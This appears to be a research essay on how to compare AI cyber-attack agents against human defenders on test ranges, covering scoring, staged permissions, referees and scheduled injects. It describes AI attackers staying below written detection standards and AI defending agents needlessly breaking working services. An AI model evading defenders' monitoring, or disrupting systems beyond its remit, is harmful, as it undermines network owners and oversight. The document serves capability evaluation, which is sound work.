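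The automated defenders used the same two commands as the human defenders but had different information. Software translated the alerts into a small set of attack steps, such as an attempt to connect to a machine, and the automated defenders saw only these steps. A fault in this software hid one type of step from them throughout the experiment. The human defenders could read the original alerts, so they may have handled false alarms better partly because they had better information rather than better judgement.

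### How the score works

Each machine has three ratings from 1 to 5. They measure how important it is to keep its data secret (confidentiality), to keep its data unaltered (integrity) and to keep the machine running (availability). At each step of a run, the defender's cost is

(confidentiality + integrity) for every machine Lore controls + availability for every machine shut down + half of availability for every machine isolated.

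The total over the run, written as a negative number, is called the return, so a return closer to zero is better.

The payroll server is rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability, so the defender loses 7 points per step if Lore controls it, 5 if the defender shuts it down and 2.5 if the defender isolates it. The software checked for new events every 30 seconds, which makes about 240 steps in two hours. If Lore took the server halfway through, the defender would lose 840 points. Isolating it from the start would lose 600, even if Lore never came near it. Assuming that isolation works, it improves the expected score only if the chance of losing the server halfway through is above 71%, so the scoring rewards defenders who wait for good evidence.

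### Two attackers that looked alike

The two people who faced the exploratory attacker had a mean return of −2,875 (standard deviation 365), and the three who faced the guided attacker had a mean of −2,956 (standard deviation 564). The table splits these returns into damage from the attack and the penalty for defending, written as positive numbers. The fixed rule acted against any machine where it detected a sign of attack. The trained program had learned in a simulator with some false and missing alerts. Simulated staff were active in all these runs.

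| Defender | Exploratory: damage | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total | Guided: damage | Guided: defence | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained program | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |

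The gap between the two attackers was almost 8,000 points without a defender but only 81 points against human defenders. The defenders prevented 83% of the exploratory attacker's damage but only 26% of the guided attacker's, and the guided attacker ultimately did slightly more damage.

Testers would therefore rank the exploratory attacker as far more dangerous on an empty network, but would find no clear difference between the two attackers with these five people defending it. A network's owner might reasonably care more about the second result, because it suggests that a modest defence can contain the exploratory attacker. But the attackers are hard to rank from that result because nearly all of the difference between them has disappeared, and confirming a real gap of 81 points would take hundreds of runs of each.

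The people also did no better than inaction against the guided attacker. They lost 2,956 points, and doing nothing would have lost 2,883. Nyberg and colleagues point out that this attacker takes few valuable machines, while the scoring deducts many points for defence. Raising the weight on damage by about 10% would bring people level with inaction. A defender who doesn't know which version is attacking can't safely do nothing. If the two versions were equally likely, inaction would lose 6,879 points on average, and defending as these people did would lose 2,916.

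### Why the gap may have closed

With five people, luck could have affected the result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two totals extends about 1,300 points either side of 81, so either attacker could have a considerable advantage that the experiment missed. But the interval is far from 8,000, so luck alone is very unlikely to have closed the gap.

Nobody faced both attackers, so the result also depends on who faced which. The two people assigned to the exploratory attacker may have been better defenders than the other three. The same automated defenders faced both attackers, which helps to show how much this matters. With the fixed rule, the gap in damage fell from about 8,000 points to 571, and with the trained program it fell to 1,377. Differences in skill between the five people are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. The narrowing is also not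 evidence that people adapted, because it occurred with the fixed rule, which did not adapt to either attacker.

The scoring penalty for defensive actions could also make two attackers look alike, for instance if one did less damage but forced defenders to shut down more machines. That did not happen here, because defenders incurred similar penalties against both attackers, and counting only damage, the attackers are 335 points apart, well within the noise. The penalty may still have influenced how people played. Defenders who know the penalties have a reason to hold back at first, which helps an attacker that goes straight for the payroll server.

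Most of the narrowing probably comes from the two commands preventing more damage against the exploratory version of the attacker than against the guided one. The exploratory version does its damage by spreading, so cutting off a few machines early can save many others. The guided version takes a short route and would have left most of the network alone anyway.

The choice of tools may affect which attackers do well in a test. Defenders who can only disconnect machines will hinder an attacker that spreads widely more than one that logs in with stolen passwords, because they can't reset the passwords. Organisers should therefore give defenders at least one proportionate response to each main technique the attackers might use. They could check the toolset by adding one action in a few pilot runs and seeing whether the attackers' ranking changes.

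It is unclear how far the result applies to attackers built on language models. Lore picks from a fixed set of techniques, and the two versions are the same program with different settings. On AISI's Zero Energy range, by contrast, language models found routes that the builders had not planned. When a defender isolates a machine, one model might find a new route while another keeps trying the old one. In that case, a restricted toolset would widen the gap between them.

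In the experiment, total scores against the exploratory attacker had a standard deviation of 365 among people, compared with 1,467 for the fixed rule and 4,745 for the trained program. The programs' responses were fixed, but small differences in the alerts could lead to very different runs. A standard deviation from two people is too imprecise to show that people are more consistent, but the results hint that replacing people with a program won't necessarily make the scores more consistent.

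### When the tools don't work as planned

Nyberg and colleagues describe several faults, some of which changed what defenders could see or do. The researchers originally included a third command, which deleted user accounts. But Lore mostly took over the main administrator account, and deleting that account broke the machine, so they dropped the command.

The first version of the isolation command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so defenders who used it to stop the attacker could no longer see what was happening on that machine. The researchers changed the command to leave the monitoring connection open.

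Some commands never took effect, for example because a queue in the monitoring software was full. The scoring still penalized the defender from the moment the command was sent. A defender who wrongly believed that a machine was offline could then misinterpret any later alert about it.

Because of another mistake, the machine where Lore started had no monitoring software for the whole experiment, so defenders could neither see activity on it nor disconnect it. They could protect the rest of the network but never remove the attacker completely. This was the same for everyone, so it didn't favour either version of Lore, but it ruled out a defence the researchers had intended to allow.

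For several runs, Lore was faulty and did very little. The researchers thought the automated defenders were blocking it until they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. After that, they ran Lore on the undefended network at the start of each day to check that its attacks still worked. Testers of AI attackers could do the same, and also try each defensive command on each machine before the scored runs. Otherwise they may credit defenders with stopping an attacker that wasn't working properly, or blame them for a command that failed.

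### Charging for harm instead of banning it

Organisers can ban a disruptive action, or allow it and penalise defenders for the harm it does. A ban makes defenders' behaviour more alike, but it also prevents them from using the action when the benefit would outweigh the harm. A penalty leaves that choice to defenders, and the results then depend on the size of the penalty.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a penalty for stopping services can matter. It covers 23 contests between two teams of AI agents, with no human defenders. The teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent defending its own machine while another attacked the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now far behind the best models, and each contest lasted 15 minutes. The defending agents had full administrator access, so they could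 change almost anything on their machine, but their team lost points if its services stopped working.

A defence counted as successful if it fixed at least one vulnerability. By this standard, 25 of the 46 teams (54.3%) defended successfully, while 13 (28.3%) broke into the other team's machine. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0193), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the two rates were equal.

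When a successful defence also required every service to stay available throughout, only 11 teams (23.9%) succeeded, which was no longer significantly different from the rate of break-ins (p = 0.81). More than half of the teams that fixed a vulnerability had therefore failed to keep everything running. Defending agents often interrupted working services by changing settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote logins. When a successful defence also had to keep the other team out, the figure fell to 7 teams (15.2%).

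The loss of significance does not prove that attack and defence were equally successful, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 points in the attackers'. Fixing one vulnerability and breaking into a machine are also different tasks, and either could be easier for reasons unrelated to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The agents weren't fully autonomous, because people sometimes had to redirect them. These limitations don't change the drop from 25 successes to 11, which came entirely from applying a stricter definition of success to the same contests.

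A test with human defenders has the same problem. A team that switches off the whole network in the first minute will stop nearly any attacker, and would get a perfect score if the scoring ignored availability. Testers should set the penalty for disruption before the first run and report damage and disruption separately, as Nyberg and colleagues did. Readers can then apply their own weights, which may differ between a hospital and a research laboratory.

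### Investigating without containing

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports on a Standoff exercise in which Positive Technologies had teams from banks, government bodies, retailers and other organisations spend eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents. The teams had to reconstruct each attack from the point of entry to the goal and work out whether a person or an AI agent was behind it. The company announced the results on 9 October 2026.

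The organisers scored the teams on technical accuracy and on the likely harm to a simulated business. Complete evidence counted for more when personal data leaked, and speed counted for more when an attack disrupted equipment. NullSec won because it preserved the most profit under the exercise's scoring method. Another team, beCloud, received an award for identifying the source of the attacks most accurately.

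Organisers can calculate how much profit a team preserved from how quickly and accurately it reported attacks, so the measure does not necessarily mean that the team stopped any. Antipov describes only investigation, and mentions no blocking of accounts or isolation of machines. Standoff's organisers treat investigation and containment as separate in their larger competition. In June 2026, according to the competition's website, Standoff 365, teams could choose a monitoring mode, in which they detected and investigated attacks, or a response mode, in which they could also repel them. On the final day, the schedule gave defenders three hours for response, at the same time as the attacks, and another three hours to finish investigating. The October exercise sounds like the monitoring mode, but it was a separate event, so the competition's rules do not establish whether the October teams could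 contain attacks.

If defenders get plenty of information but can't act on the network, the test is easier to repeat. They can't change what the attacker does, so testers can use recorded attacks, as in the experiment with two histories, to compare how long different AI attackers remain unnoticed. But a recording can't show how an attacker copes with losing a password or a machine, because the defenders can't take either away.

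The October exercise ranked the defending teams and was not designed to compare attackers. The attacks came from a mixture of people and AI agents. The agents may also have been too unreliable for a fair comparison. In a September trial, only 33 of 310 agents completed a full practice attack.

On the training range, the company handles this unreliability by letting an expert step in when an agent's mistake would stop the exercise. Antipov explains that the range's older scripted attacks follow the same general course each time, while the AI agents can choose different routes to the same goal. The expert's help keeps the session useful for the defenders. In a comparison of attackers, it would hide failures that the testers want to count, and the weakest agents would get the most help.

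Testers could use both kinds of toolset in one study. Many analysts could first investigate recordings of each attacker, which would show how easy it is to detect. A smaller number could then defend in live runs, with the power to isolate machines and reset passwords. Together, the results would distinguish an attacker that is hard to detect but fails once it loses a machine from one that is easy to detect but recovers well. With only a single score from the live runs, the two might look the same.

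## Permissions that widen in stages

Staged permissions widen during a run, unlike a fixed list of actions. Defenders start with the mildest actions and gain stronger ones when stated conditions are met. Organisers have to decide which actions belong in each stage and what unlocks it.

### Five rungs

In the first stage, defenders may only observe. They can read alerts, search logs and examine machines, which should not disturb anybody's work. In the next stage, they may also isolate one machine. An employee can then no longer use that computer, and the intruder loses access to it but keeps any passwords already stolen from it.

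On the third rung, defenders may revoke accounts by disabling them, resetting passwords and ending open sessions, which shuts a stolen account out of every machine at once. The fourth rung lets them cut off a network segment, such as all the research machines. This can contain an intruder even if nobody knows which of those machines it controls, but it also cuts off everyone who works on them. On the top rung, defenders may shut down a service such as email for the whole company.

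The order of the rungs is only a rough guide to how much harm an action can do. Disabling a trainee's account does less damage than isolating the main file server, but disabling the account that runs the payroll software could delay everybody's pay. Organisers should therefore assign both types of action and particular machines and accounts to rungs.

Designers of automated defenders have published similar staged permissions. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe an AI system that gathers information freely but can take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, only after a second AI agent has checked the reasoning. A person must approve before it disconnects a machine or shuts down a network segment. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) requires an analyst's countersignature even for reversible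 containment, and a named approver with a recorded justification for anything that affects customers or is hard to undo.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) would let a machine act immediately if the organisation can reverse the action within a tolerable time. By that test, both commands in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment belonged in a late stage of permissions, because defenders could not undo either during a run.

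### What unlocks a rung

Organisers can unlock a stage of permissions when defenders submit evidence that meets a written standard. Two teams that submit the same evidence get the same permissions, so the rule itself adds no variation between teams, although they will still differ in how quickly they find the evidence. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) argues that fixed rules are easier to inspect, reproduce and test at their boundaries than probabilistic decisions. Organisers could test the boundaries before the scored runs by submitting requests that fall just short of the standard.

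An elapsed-time rule is even easier to apply, because nobody has to assess any evidence. But it makes the defenders' powers depend on the clock rather than on what they have found. Suppose defenders on Zero Energy could cut off a segment only after 20 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would be over before then, while GPT-6 Astra would face the stronger defence for more than half of its median run. The rule would widen the gap between fast and slow attackers without testing anything else about them. Starting the clock when defenders make a request avoids much of this problem.

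The remaining option is to let a referee approve each request. A referee can weigh evidence that the rule writers did not foresee, which is useful against attackers that invent techniques, but approval then depends on who is refereeing.

### One incident under two ladders

Consider an invented incident on a network with these written conditions. The organisers have also listed the kinds of record that count as suspicious.

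| Rung | Written condition |
|---|---|
| Observe | None |
| Isolate a machine | Suspicious records about it from two different monitoring systems |
| Revoke an account | A record of its use on a machine that qualifies for isolation |
| Cut off a segment | Three machines in it that qualify for isolation |
| Shut down a service | A record of an unauthorised administrator on its server |

At 10:00, software on a research file server reports a login from an office computer that has never connected to the server before. At 10:20, the firewall records the file server sending data to an unfamiliar outside address. At 10:30, the attacker will move from the file server to the database that holds the company's research.

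Under the written ladder, the team can't isolate the file server at 10:05 because it has only one record. It finds the firewall record at 10:22, isolates the server and stops the attacker eight minutes before the move. A slower team that found the record at 10:35 would be too late, but that difference would come from the defenders' skill.

Now suppose a referee decides, and the same team asks at 10:05 with only the login as evidence. One referee approves immediately, because an office computer has no obvious reason to connect to that server. Another thinks a researcher may be working at a colleague's desk and asks for more evidence. When the team returns at 10:22 with the firewall record, this referee wonders whether the transfer is a backup and approves only at 10:40, after the attacker has reached the database. The outcome depended on the referee, since the attacker, defenders and evidence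 were the same in both runs.

Variation in referees' strictness adds a term to the earlier variance model. Let R be the standard deviation of its effect on a run. If R is 1.5 hours and each run gets a randomly chosen referee, the squared noise in the earlier crossover example rises from 6.25 to 8.5, and the number of defenders needed rises from about 25 to about 34.

Giving each defender the same referee for both runs cancels out the effect of the referee's general strictness, just as the crossover cancels out the effect of the defender's skill. The worst arrangement would be to use one referee for all of attacker A's runs and another for all of B's. The difference in strictness between two such referees has a standard deviation of about 2.1 hours, slightly more than the true 2-hour difference between the attackers, and adding runs would not reduce it.

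Referees can also give away information. If a referee can see the attacker's moves and approves only correct requests, defenders can find the intruder by asking to isolate every machine in turn. Whoever rules on requests should therefore see only the evidence that defenders submit.

### Getting referees to agree

Written criteria can narrow a referee's discretion without removing it. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) requires an AI defender justifying containment to cite concrete evidence such as log records, weigh the threat to data against the loss of availability, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. Human defenders could address the same three points on a form, but it should be short so that fast writers don't get permission sooner.

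Organisers can then measure how far two referees agree by having them rule separately on the same requests from pilot runs. Suppose that out of 50 requests, both approve 24 and both refuse 16. Only the first referee approves another 6, and only the second approves the last 4. They agree on 80%, but two people who approve more than half of all requests will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

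kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The referees approve 60% and 56% of requests, so chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44, or about 0.51, and kappa is about 0.59. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every request gets the same answer. If both referees approved the same 45 of the 50 requests and disagreed on the other 5, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be about zero. The pilot would then provide almost no evidence about whether they can tell a good request from a bad one.

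In *SoK*, a review of research on incident response, Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) treated a kappa of 0.61 as acceptable when two people independently built classifications of the same material. The referees in the example fall just short of that. But the threshold is a convention, and sorting research findings differs from ruling on a request during an attack. The estimate is also imprecise with only 50 requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.82. Organisers should look at each disagreement as well as the overall figure, because requests to shut down a service will be rare and one ruling could decide the outcome of a run.

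When Biege and colleagues disagreed about which publications to include, they talked until they reached a consensus. Referees can do the same after a pilot and rewrite the criteria that caused the disagreement, but they can't easily do so during a scored run because the attacker keeps moving while they talk. Organisers therefore need a rule for ties, such as refusing the request until the defenders add new evidence, and should publish how often they used it.

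### Approval in real SOCs

Defenders in a real company rarely have unlimited authority, so a test that lets them shut down email on a hunch may make the attacker's task unrealistically hard. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide for people who run security operations centers (SOCs), recommends a charter signed by executives that sets out the SOC's authority, and written response steps and escalation paths. It also says analysts need enough structure to be consistent and enough freedom to act on intuition, which is close to the aim of bounded free play.

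Organisations usually require approval because a mistaken action can do harm. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) expects organisations to automate responses to well-understood threats but to require approval before restricting access, because a false alarm could lock a legitimate user out of a critical application. Practitioners interviewed for *Security Incident Response Criteria* (2015) also described disputes over whether to put a customer-facing system back into service or investigate it more fully first. Ten of the fifteen said that response teams often had trouble getting the security data they needed, so in practice defenders may not have full access even at the observation stage.

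Many published approval rules apply to software or outside contractors, and they may be stricter than the rules for a company's own analysts. Customers of Trend Micro's managed security service can set its approval process for response actions to approve requests automatically. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 70% of security professionals said AI in their security operations center could act with human approval, and 14% said it could act independently.

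A CISA exercise called SILENTSHIELD shows how a lack of authority can hinder human defenders. In 2023, CISA's staff broke into a US federal organisation and remained there for five months before telling its SOC. When the defenders tried to collect evidence, they could not take affected servers offline to copy them, because the organisation had no procedure for doing so without disrupting its work. CISA found that the SOC "lacked the agency to rapidly update or deploy rulesets" because several IT teams controlled the tools. System administrators had also spent weeks investigating strange network traffic without the SOC's knowledge. The attackers noticed the investigation and reinstalled their software elsewhere.

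This supports limiting defenders' authority in a test, but it doesn't show how long a normal approval should take. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but the stages they timed end when the recommendation reaches the analyst's screen. Organisers who want a realistic delay will probably have to ask several SOCs for their records.

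### Attackers that stay below the standard

Attackers can also plan around a written standard. Under the invented ladder, an AI system that never triggers two monitoring systems on the same machine will never lose a machine, even if every defender suspects it. A high score might then reflect a gap in the organisers' rules more than an ability to defeat a SOC.

However, real attackers do exploit written rules. In SILENTSHIELD, CISA's team could read the monitoring software's detection rules from machines it had compromised. The rules included exceptions for certain folders, so the team knew where it could safely put its own software. An AI attacker that works out what evidence a SOC needs, and avoids leaving it, has a dangerous skill that testers should want to measure.

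A high score reflects that skill only to the extent that the standard matches practice. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that, in CISA's 2026 comparison of two SOCs, the water organisation quarantined its workstations after medium-severity alerts. A test that required a high-severity alert before isolating a machine, as some organisations might, would have prohibited the response that worked and overstated the threat to that organisation.

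Testers can separate the two explanations by asking defenders to record every action they would take if they had permission. If the defenders want to isolate a server at 10:05 but meet the standard only at 10:22, the ladder delayed them by 17 minutes. If they never suspect the server, the attacker did hide successfully. Testers could also run the comparison under two standards to see if the ranking changes, or let each team isolate one machine per run without evidence. The free isolation would give experienced analysts some room to act on a hunch, but it would make the test slightly less repeatable.

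### Professionals and AI agents on a university network

At the extreme, defenders can watch a test but never act. Researchers from Stanford University and the security company Gray Swan came close to this when they compared AI agents with professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems. They used a real university network of about 8,000 machines, as described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies the network as Stanford's computer science network.

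Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities, and the researchers scored each valid finding by its technical complexity and severity. They counted up to ten hours of work. One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4. Another version, built on different models, scored 53.2. The models date from 2025 and are far behind today's best.

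The university's IT staff knew about the test. One of them monitored the network's logs for problems, and the team manually approved flagged actions that the university would otherwise have blocked. A researcher also watched each AI agent and could stop it if it did something unsafe or left the permitted part of the network. These precautions were sensible on a network that students and staff were using, but they meant that an attacker who set off an alert could carry on. Lin and colleagues write that "authentic defensive conditions were absent".

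The study is therefore good evidence that the agents could find and exploit weaknesses on a large, untidy network, but it can't show whether they would have kept their access once somebody responded. The scoring didn't reward stealth either. Its "detection complexity" component measures how hard a vulnerability is to find, not how hard the attacker is to detect. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, which helped it investigate many targets, but on a defended network the extra activity might have exposed it sooner.

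Jones concludes from the results that AI agents can already cause real-world harm. That is plausible for networks where nobody responds to alerts, and CISA's exercises suggest that such networks exist. But ARTEMIS might not have outperformed nine of the ten professionals against an active SOC, since the professionals might have been better at avoiding detection or recovering from a lost account.

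The staff's approvals could have provided some of the missing evidence, but Lin and colleagues did not report how many actions the staff approved or which attackers had taken them. With a record of when each action was flagged, testers could treat an attacker's first flagged action as the earliest point at which the staff would have blocked it. Findings from before that point would probably have survived on a defended network, and later ones might not have. This method would probably still understate how well the attackers could hide, because they had little reason to try. Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas of such networks for repeatable tests, which would let the staff isolate machines and revoke accounts without interrupting anyone's work.

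## Scheduled injects

An inject is an event, such as a request from a manager or a warning from a supplier, that the organisers introduce at a planned point in a run. Injects give all defenders some of the same problems, but each defender still decides how to handle them.

### The master list of events

Organisers of large exercises write their injects into a master scenario events list. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), a US manual for emergency exercises, describes the list as a timeline of scripted events and expected responses. Each entry gives a time, sender, recipient, message and expected response, and the objective it serves. The list goes to the people who run and evaluate the exercise, but not to the players. If players act sooner than expected, the organisers note the time and let play continue.

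An invented list for a cyber range might include these entries:

| When | Inject | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 30 | A manager asks for a list of all administrator accounts | Adds work |
| Minute 60 | A supplier warns that criminals are exploiting its backup software | Supplies information |
| Minute 90 | The sales department asks the team to restore a file server from yesterday's backup | Forces a decision |
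| Minute 150, if the team has not acted on the warning | The supplier phones to repeat it | Restarts a stalled run |

The request for a list of accounts is meant to take up the defenders' time. People who have nothing to do but wait for an attack will probably notice it sooner than a busy SOC would. ISEAGE's *Competition Rules*, written for a student contest, describe similar events called anomalies, some of which are meant only to complicate the defenders' duties. The request to restore the server forces a decision because restoring it would remove an intruder's software but could also destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

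The repeated warning is a contingency inject, which organisers send only if players fail to take an expected action. In training, it gives a struggling team another chance to learn. In a comparison of AI attackers, it would give extra help to defenders who were doing badly, and an attacker that had distracted them from the first warning would lose some of its advantage. Testers should therefore leave out the repeated warning and use contingency injects only for stalls unrelated to the attack, such as when a team is waiting for a reply that a referee forgot to send.

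### The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition and Locked Shields

In the US Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams of up to eight students defend a business network against professional penetration testers. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams gain points for keeping services running and completing injects, and lose points when attackers break in. An inject can also allow defenders to do more. For example, teams may move a scored service to another system only if an inject or a local rule allows it.

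NECCDL, which runs the competition's Northeast region, awards half of the points for injects and half for working services. Attackers can take away up to half of the total. Each inject has a deadline, late answers earn nothing, and teams do not know how much each inject is worth. A team can therefore lose as many points by ignoring every inject as it can through break-ins, so students have good reason to finish a report before looking at an alert. An AI attacker would probably do better against these students than against a team that cared only about the attack. Organisers who compare attackers should tell defenders how much the injects count and keep the weights the same in every run.

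In 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in two CCDC events as a defender against human attackers, the reverse of the design discussed here. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude came 10th of 28 teams in a regional qualifier and sixth of nine in the regional competition. The conditions were unequal because the attackers in the qualifier targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the students, and in the regional competition Claude did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

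According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a team of Anthropic's AI agents came seventh of 11 in the national final in April 2026. A human attacker there used AI agents against a student team, which is closer to a test of an AI attacker against human defenders. But he directed the agents himself, and the competition ranked the defenders rather than the attackers.

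Locked Shields is an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day event in which each team defends more than 140 physical and virtual machines while dealing with a steady flow of questions from simulated users. Other injects require legal advice or answers to the media.

Such tasks can decide which team ranks higher. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) gives scores for four of the 18 teams in the 2024 exercise. Team H lost 9,610 points to attacks and Team F lost 6,361, yet Team H finished about 1,000 points ahead because it had earned almost 5,000 more points for legal work. Counting legal work makes sense in an exercise that trains lawyers as well as technicians. In a test of AI attackers, however, a combined score would make an attacker look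 weaker when the defenders wrote good legal advice, so testers should report inject scores separately from attack results.

How much work an inject creates also depends on the defenders' tools. A member of the winning team told Tammsoo that they had used a language model to answer simulated users quickly. The same requests will take much more attention from a team without such an assistant than from a team with one.

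Locked Shields also changes from year to year. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that the 2025 exercise introduced a redesigned scoring system and injects about quantum computing. New material keeps training useful but makes scores from different years hard to compare. Testers who want to compare a new AI system with last year's would need to keep at least some events unchanged.

### Clock or trigger

Organisers can send an inject at a fixed time or in response to an event in the run. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) describes software that supports both methods in exercises based on simulated incidents. An inject might arrive after 20 minutes, or when a team completes or fails to complete a particular step.

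Suppose the request to restore the file server arrives at minute 90 in every run. The request helps the defenders in a run where the attacker is already on the server, because restoring it removes the attacker's software. In a run where the attacker is elsewhere, the request helps the attacker, because the defenders spend 20 minutes on a routine job while the attack continues.

Organisers could instead send the request ten minutes after the attacker reaches the file server. The attacker would then have reached the server in every run that includes the request. But the request might come at minute 40 against a fast attacker and in the ninth hour against a slow one, when the defenders are tired. If the attacker never reached the server, the request would not come at all. A request sent at a fixed time would come at the same point on the clock in every run, but the attacker's progress by then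 would vary.

A trigger based on the attacker's progress also breaks the rule that limits must not depend on who is winning. Using the defenders' reports as the trigger avoids this problem. For example, once a team reports that an intruder controls the file server, a manager could ask the team to keep it running until the end of the day. The team would face the decision at a point when it made sense, and would learn nothing new about the attacker from the request.

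Shreeve, Gardiner and colleagues extended the use of triggers in an exercise where professionals play the security chief of a large financial company. The software chooses events according to the company's current weaknesses, so players' earlier spending decisions affect which attacks they face. On a cyber range, the AI attacker already exploits whatever weaknesses the defenders leave, so organisers have less need for injects that target them.

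Triggers can also fail. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, drew lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants. Triggers let each team work at its own pace, but an exercise could stall when a team missed an action that the designer had thought obvious. When several teams needed an instructor's response, some had to wait while others moved on. Testers can avoid stalls by setting a time when each inject goes out even if its trigger hasn't fired, and can avoid the waits by scoring answers after the run.

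For most injects in a comparison, a fixed time is probably a better trigger than a condition, because it is easy to repeat and nobody has to judge whether the condition has been met. Circumstances at minute 90 will differ between runs, but partly because of what the attacker has done by then, which the test is supposed to measure. Organisers should still schedule the important injects early, because a fast attacker may finish before a late inject arrives.

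### Adjusting results for defenders' skill

If every defender meets the same standard events, the scores on those events measure the defenders' skill. Testers can use these scores to correct the results when one attacker happened to face better defenders than another.

Suppose separate groups of defenders face attackers A and B, and A's group scores five points higher on average in the standard events. Among defenders who face the same attacker, each extra point goes with 12 more minutes of delay. A's defenders would therefore have delayed any attacker by about an hour more than B's, and A looks an hour slower than it should. The correction for each run is

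adjusted time = recorded time − slope × (defender's event score − average event score),

where the slope is the 12 minutes per point.

The benefit depends on how well the event scores predict the final outcome. If the two have a correlation of 0.6 among defenders who face the same attacker, the adjustment removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance between defenders. In the earlier example with separate groups, this would reduce the squared noise from 15.25 to 9.76 and the number of defenders needed per attacker from about 60 to about 38.

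A crossover already removes most of this variance by comparing each defender with themselves, so the adjustment would add little. The test would still need about 25 defenders. The adjustment helps most with separate groups, which organisers may have to use if people can attend only one run. It would also help testers who suspect carry-over and want to analyse only the first runs of a crossover. The 12 or 13 defenders per attacker would then be as informative as about 20 without it, though still far fewer than 60.

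The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, but there is some evidence that the same defenders tend to do well at both tasks. Tammsoo cites an analysis of regional CCDC events in 2020, in which more experienced teams did better at injects, at keeping services running and at limiting attacks. Some injects will predict defence much better than others. Of the four Locked Shields teams, Team H had the highest legal score and also the heaviest losses to attacks. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, but a standard event that resembles the defence itself seems safer. Testers could give every defender the same short scripted intrusion and score how quickly each one finds and contains it.

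Organisers should not recruit fewer people based on a guessed correlation. Even with 76 defenders, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.73, so the adjustment might remove between 19% and 53% of the variance.

The standard events should also happen before the AI attacker starts. Otherwise the attacker can affect the scores that testers use to correct its result. If a noisy attacker kept its defenders so busy that they lost five points on the standard events, the formula would treat them as less skilled than they were. It would then add an hour to the attacker's time relative to its rival's, which would penalise it for distracting the defenders.

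### When injects interfere with the test

An inject can reveal the attack. A defender asked to restore a file server may notice a well-hidden intruder there. Organisers can choose the machines at random before the run and spread routine requests across the network, so that a request doesn't indicate where the attacker is. Keeping requests away from the attacker's expected route can't prevent such discoveries, because an AI attacker may take a different route.

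Neither the person who sends the injects nor the referee who rules on requests should see the attacker's moves. Referees also need a rule for answering questions. For example, the NSA (2016) rules for a US cyber defence exercise let teams ask referees about injects but barred referees from giving privileged information to individual teams.

Defenders may also learn the schedule. CCDC teams must leave inject papers in the competition area, and their coaches may not discuss injects with them during competition hours. These rules limit leaks between people, but in a crossover the same person plays twice. Someone who had to restore a server at minute 90 of the first run may have a backup ready by minute 80 of the second. Organisers should write two lists of similar difficulty, with different tasks and times, and balance which list goes with which attacker, as they do with the two networks. If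 they reuse events from one year to the next, they should also recruit defenders who have not seen them.

The most serious risk is that an inject decides the outcome. If restoring the file server at minute 90 always removes an attacker from it, the result may depend on where the attacker was at that moment. An order to reconnect an isolated machine could let a beaten attacker back in, much as the referees in Millennium Challenge let Blue keep playing.

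Testers can check for this with little effort by running the same attacker against a scripted defender, with and without the inject. The script must carry out the request as a person would. If the inject greatly changes the attacker's success rate, testers should drop or weaken it, for instance by asking defenders to restore one folder instead of the whole server. With twenty runs of each kind, testers would reliably detect only a change of about 45 percentage points or more, so weaker effects could remain in the test. They should therefore record where the attacker was when each inject arrived, and check whether the ranking depends on a few runs that an inject ended.

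## Whether the limits are worth their cost

Bounded free play is a good way to compare AI attackers only if four premises hold:

1. The limits reduce the noise in the results by more than they reduce the difference between attackers. Otherwise free play needs fewer defenders.
2. Defenders still adapt in ways that affect the attack. Otherwise a script would do the same job for less.
3. Attackers rank in the same order under other reasonable limits. Otherwise the result holds only for the limits that the organisers happened to choose.
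4. The defenders have to be people. Otherwise AI defenders could repeat the test far more cheaply.

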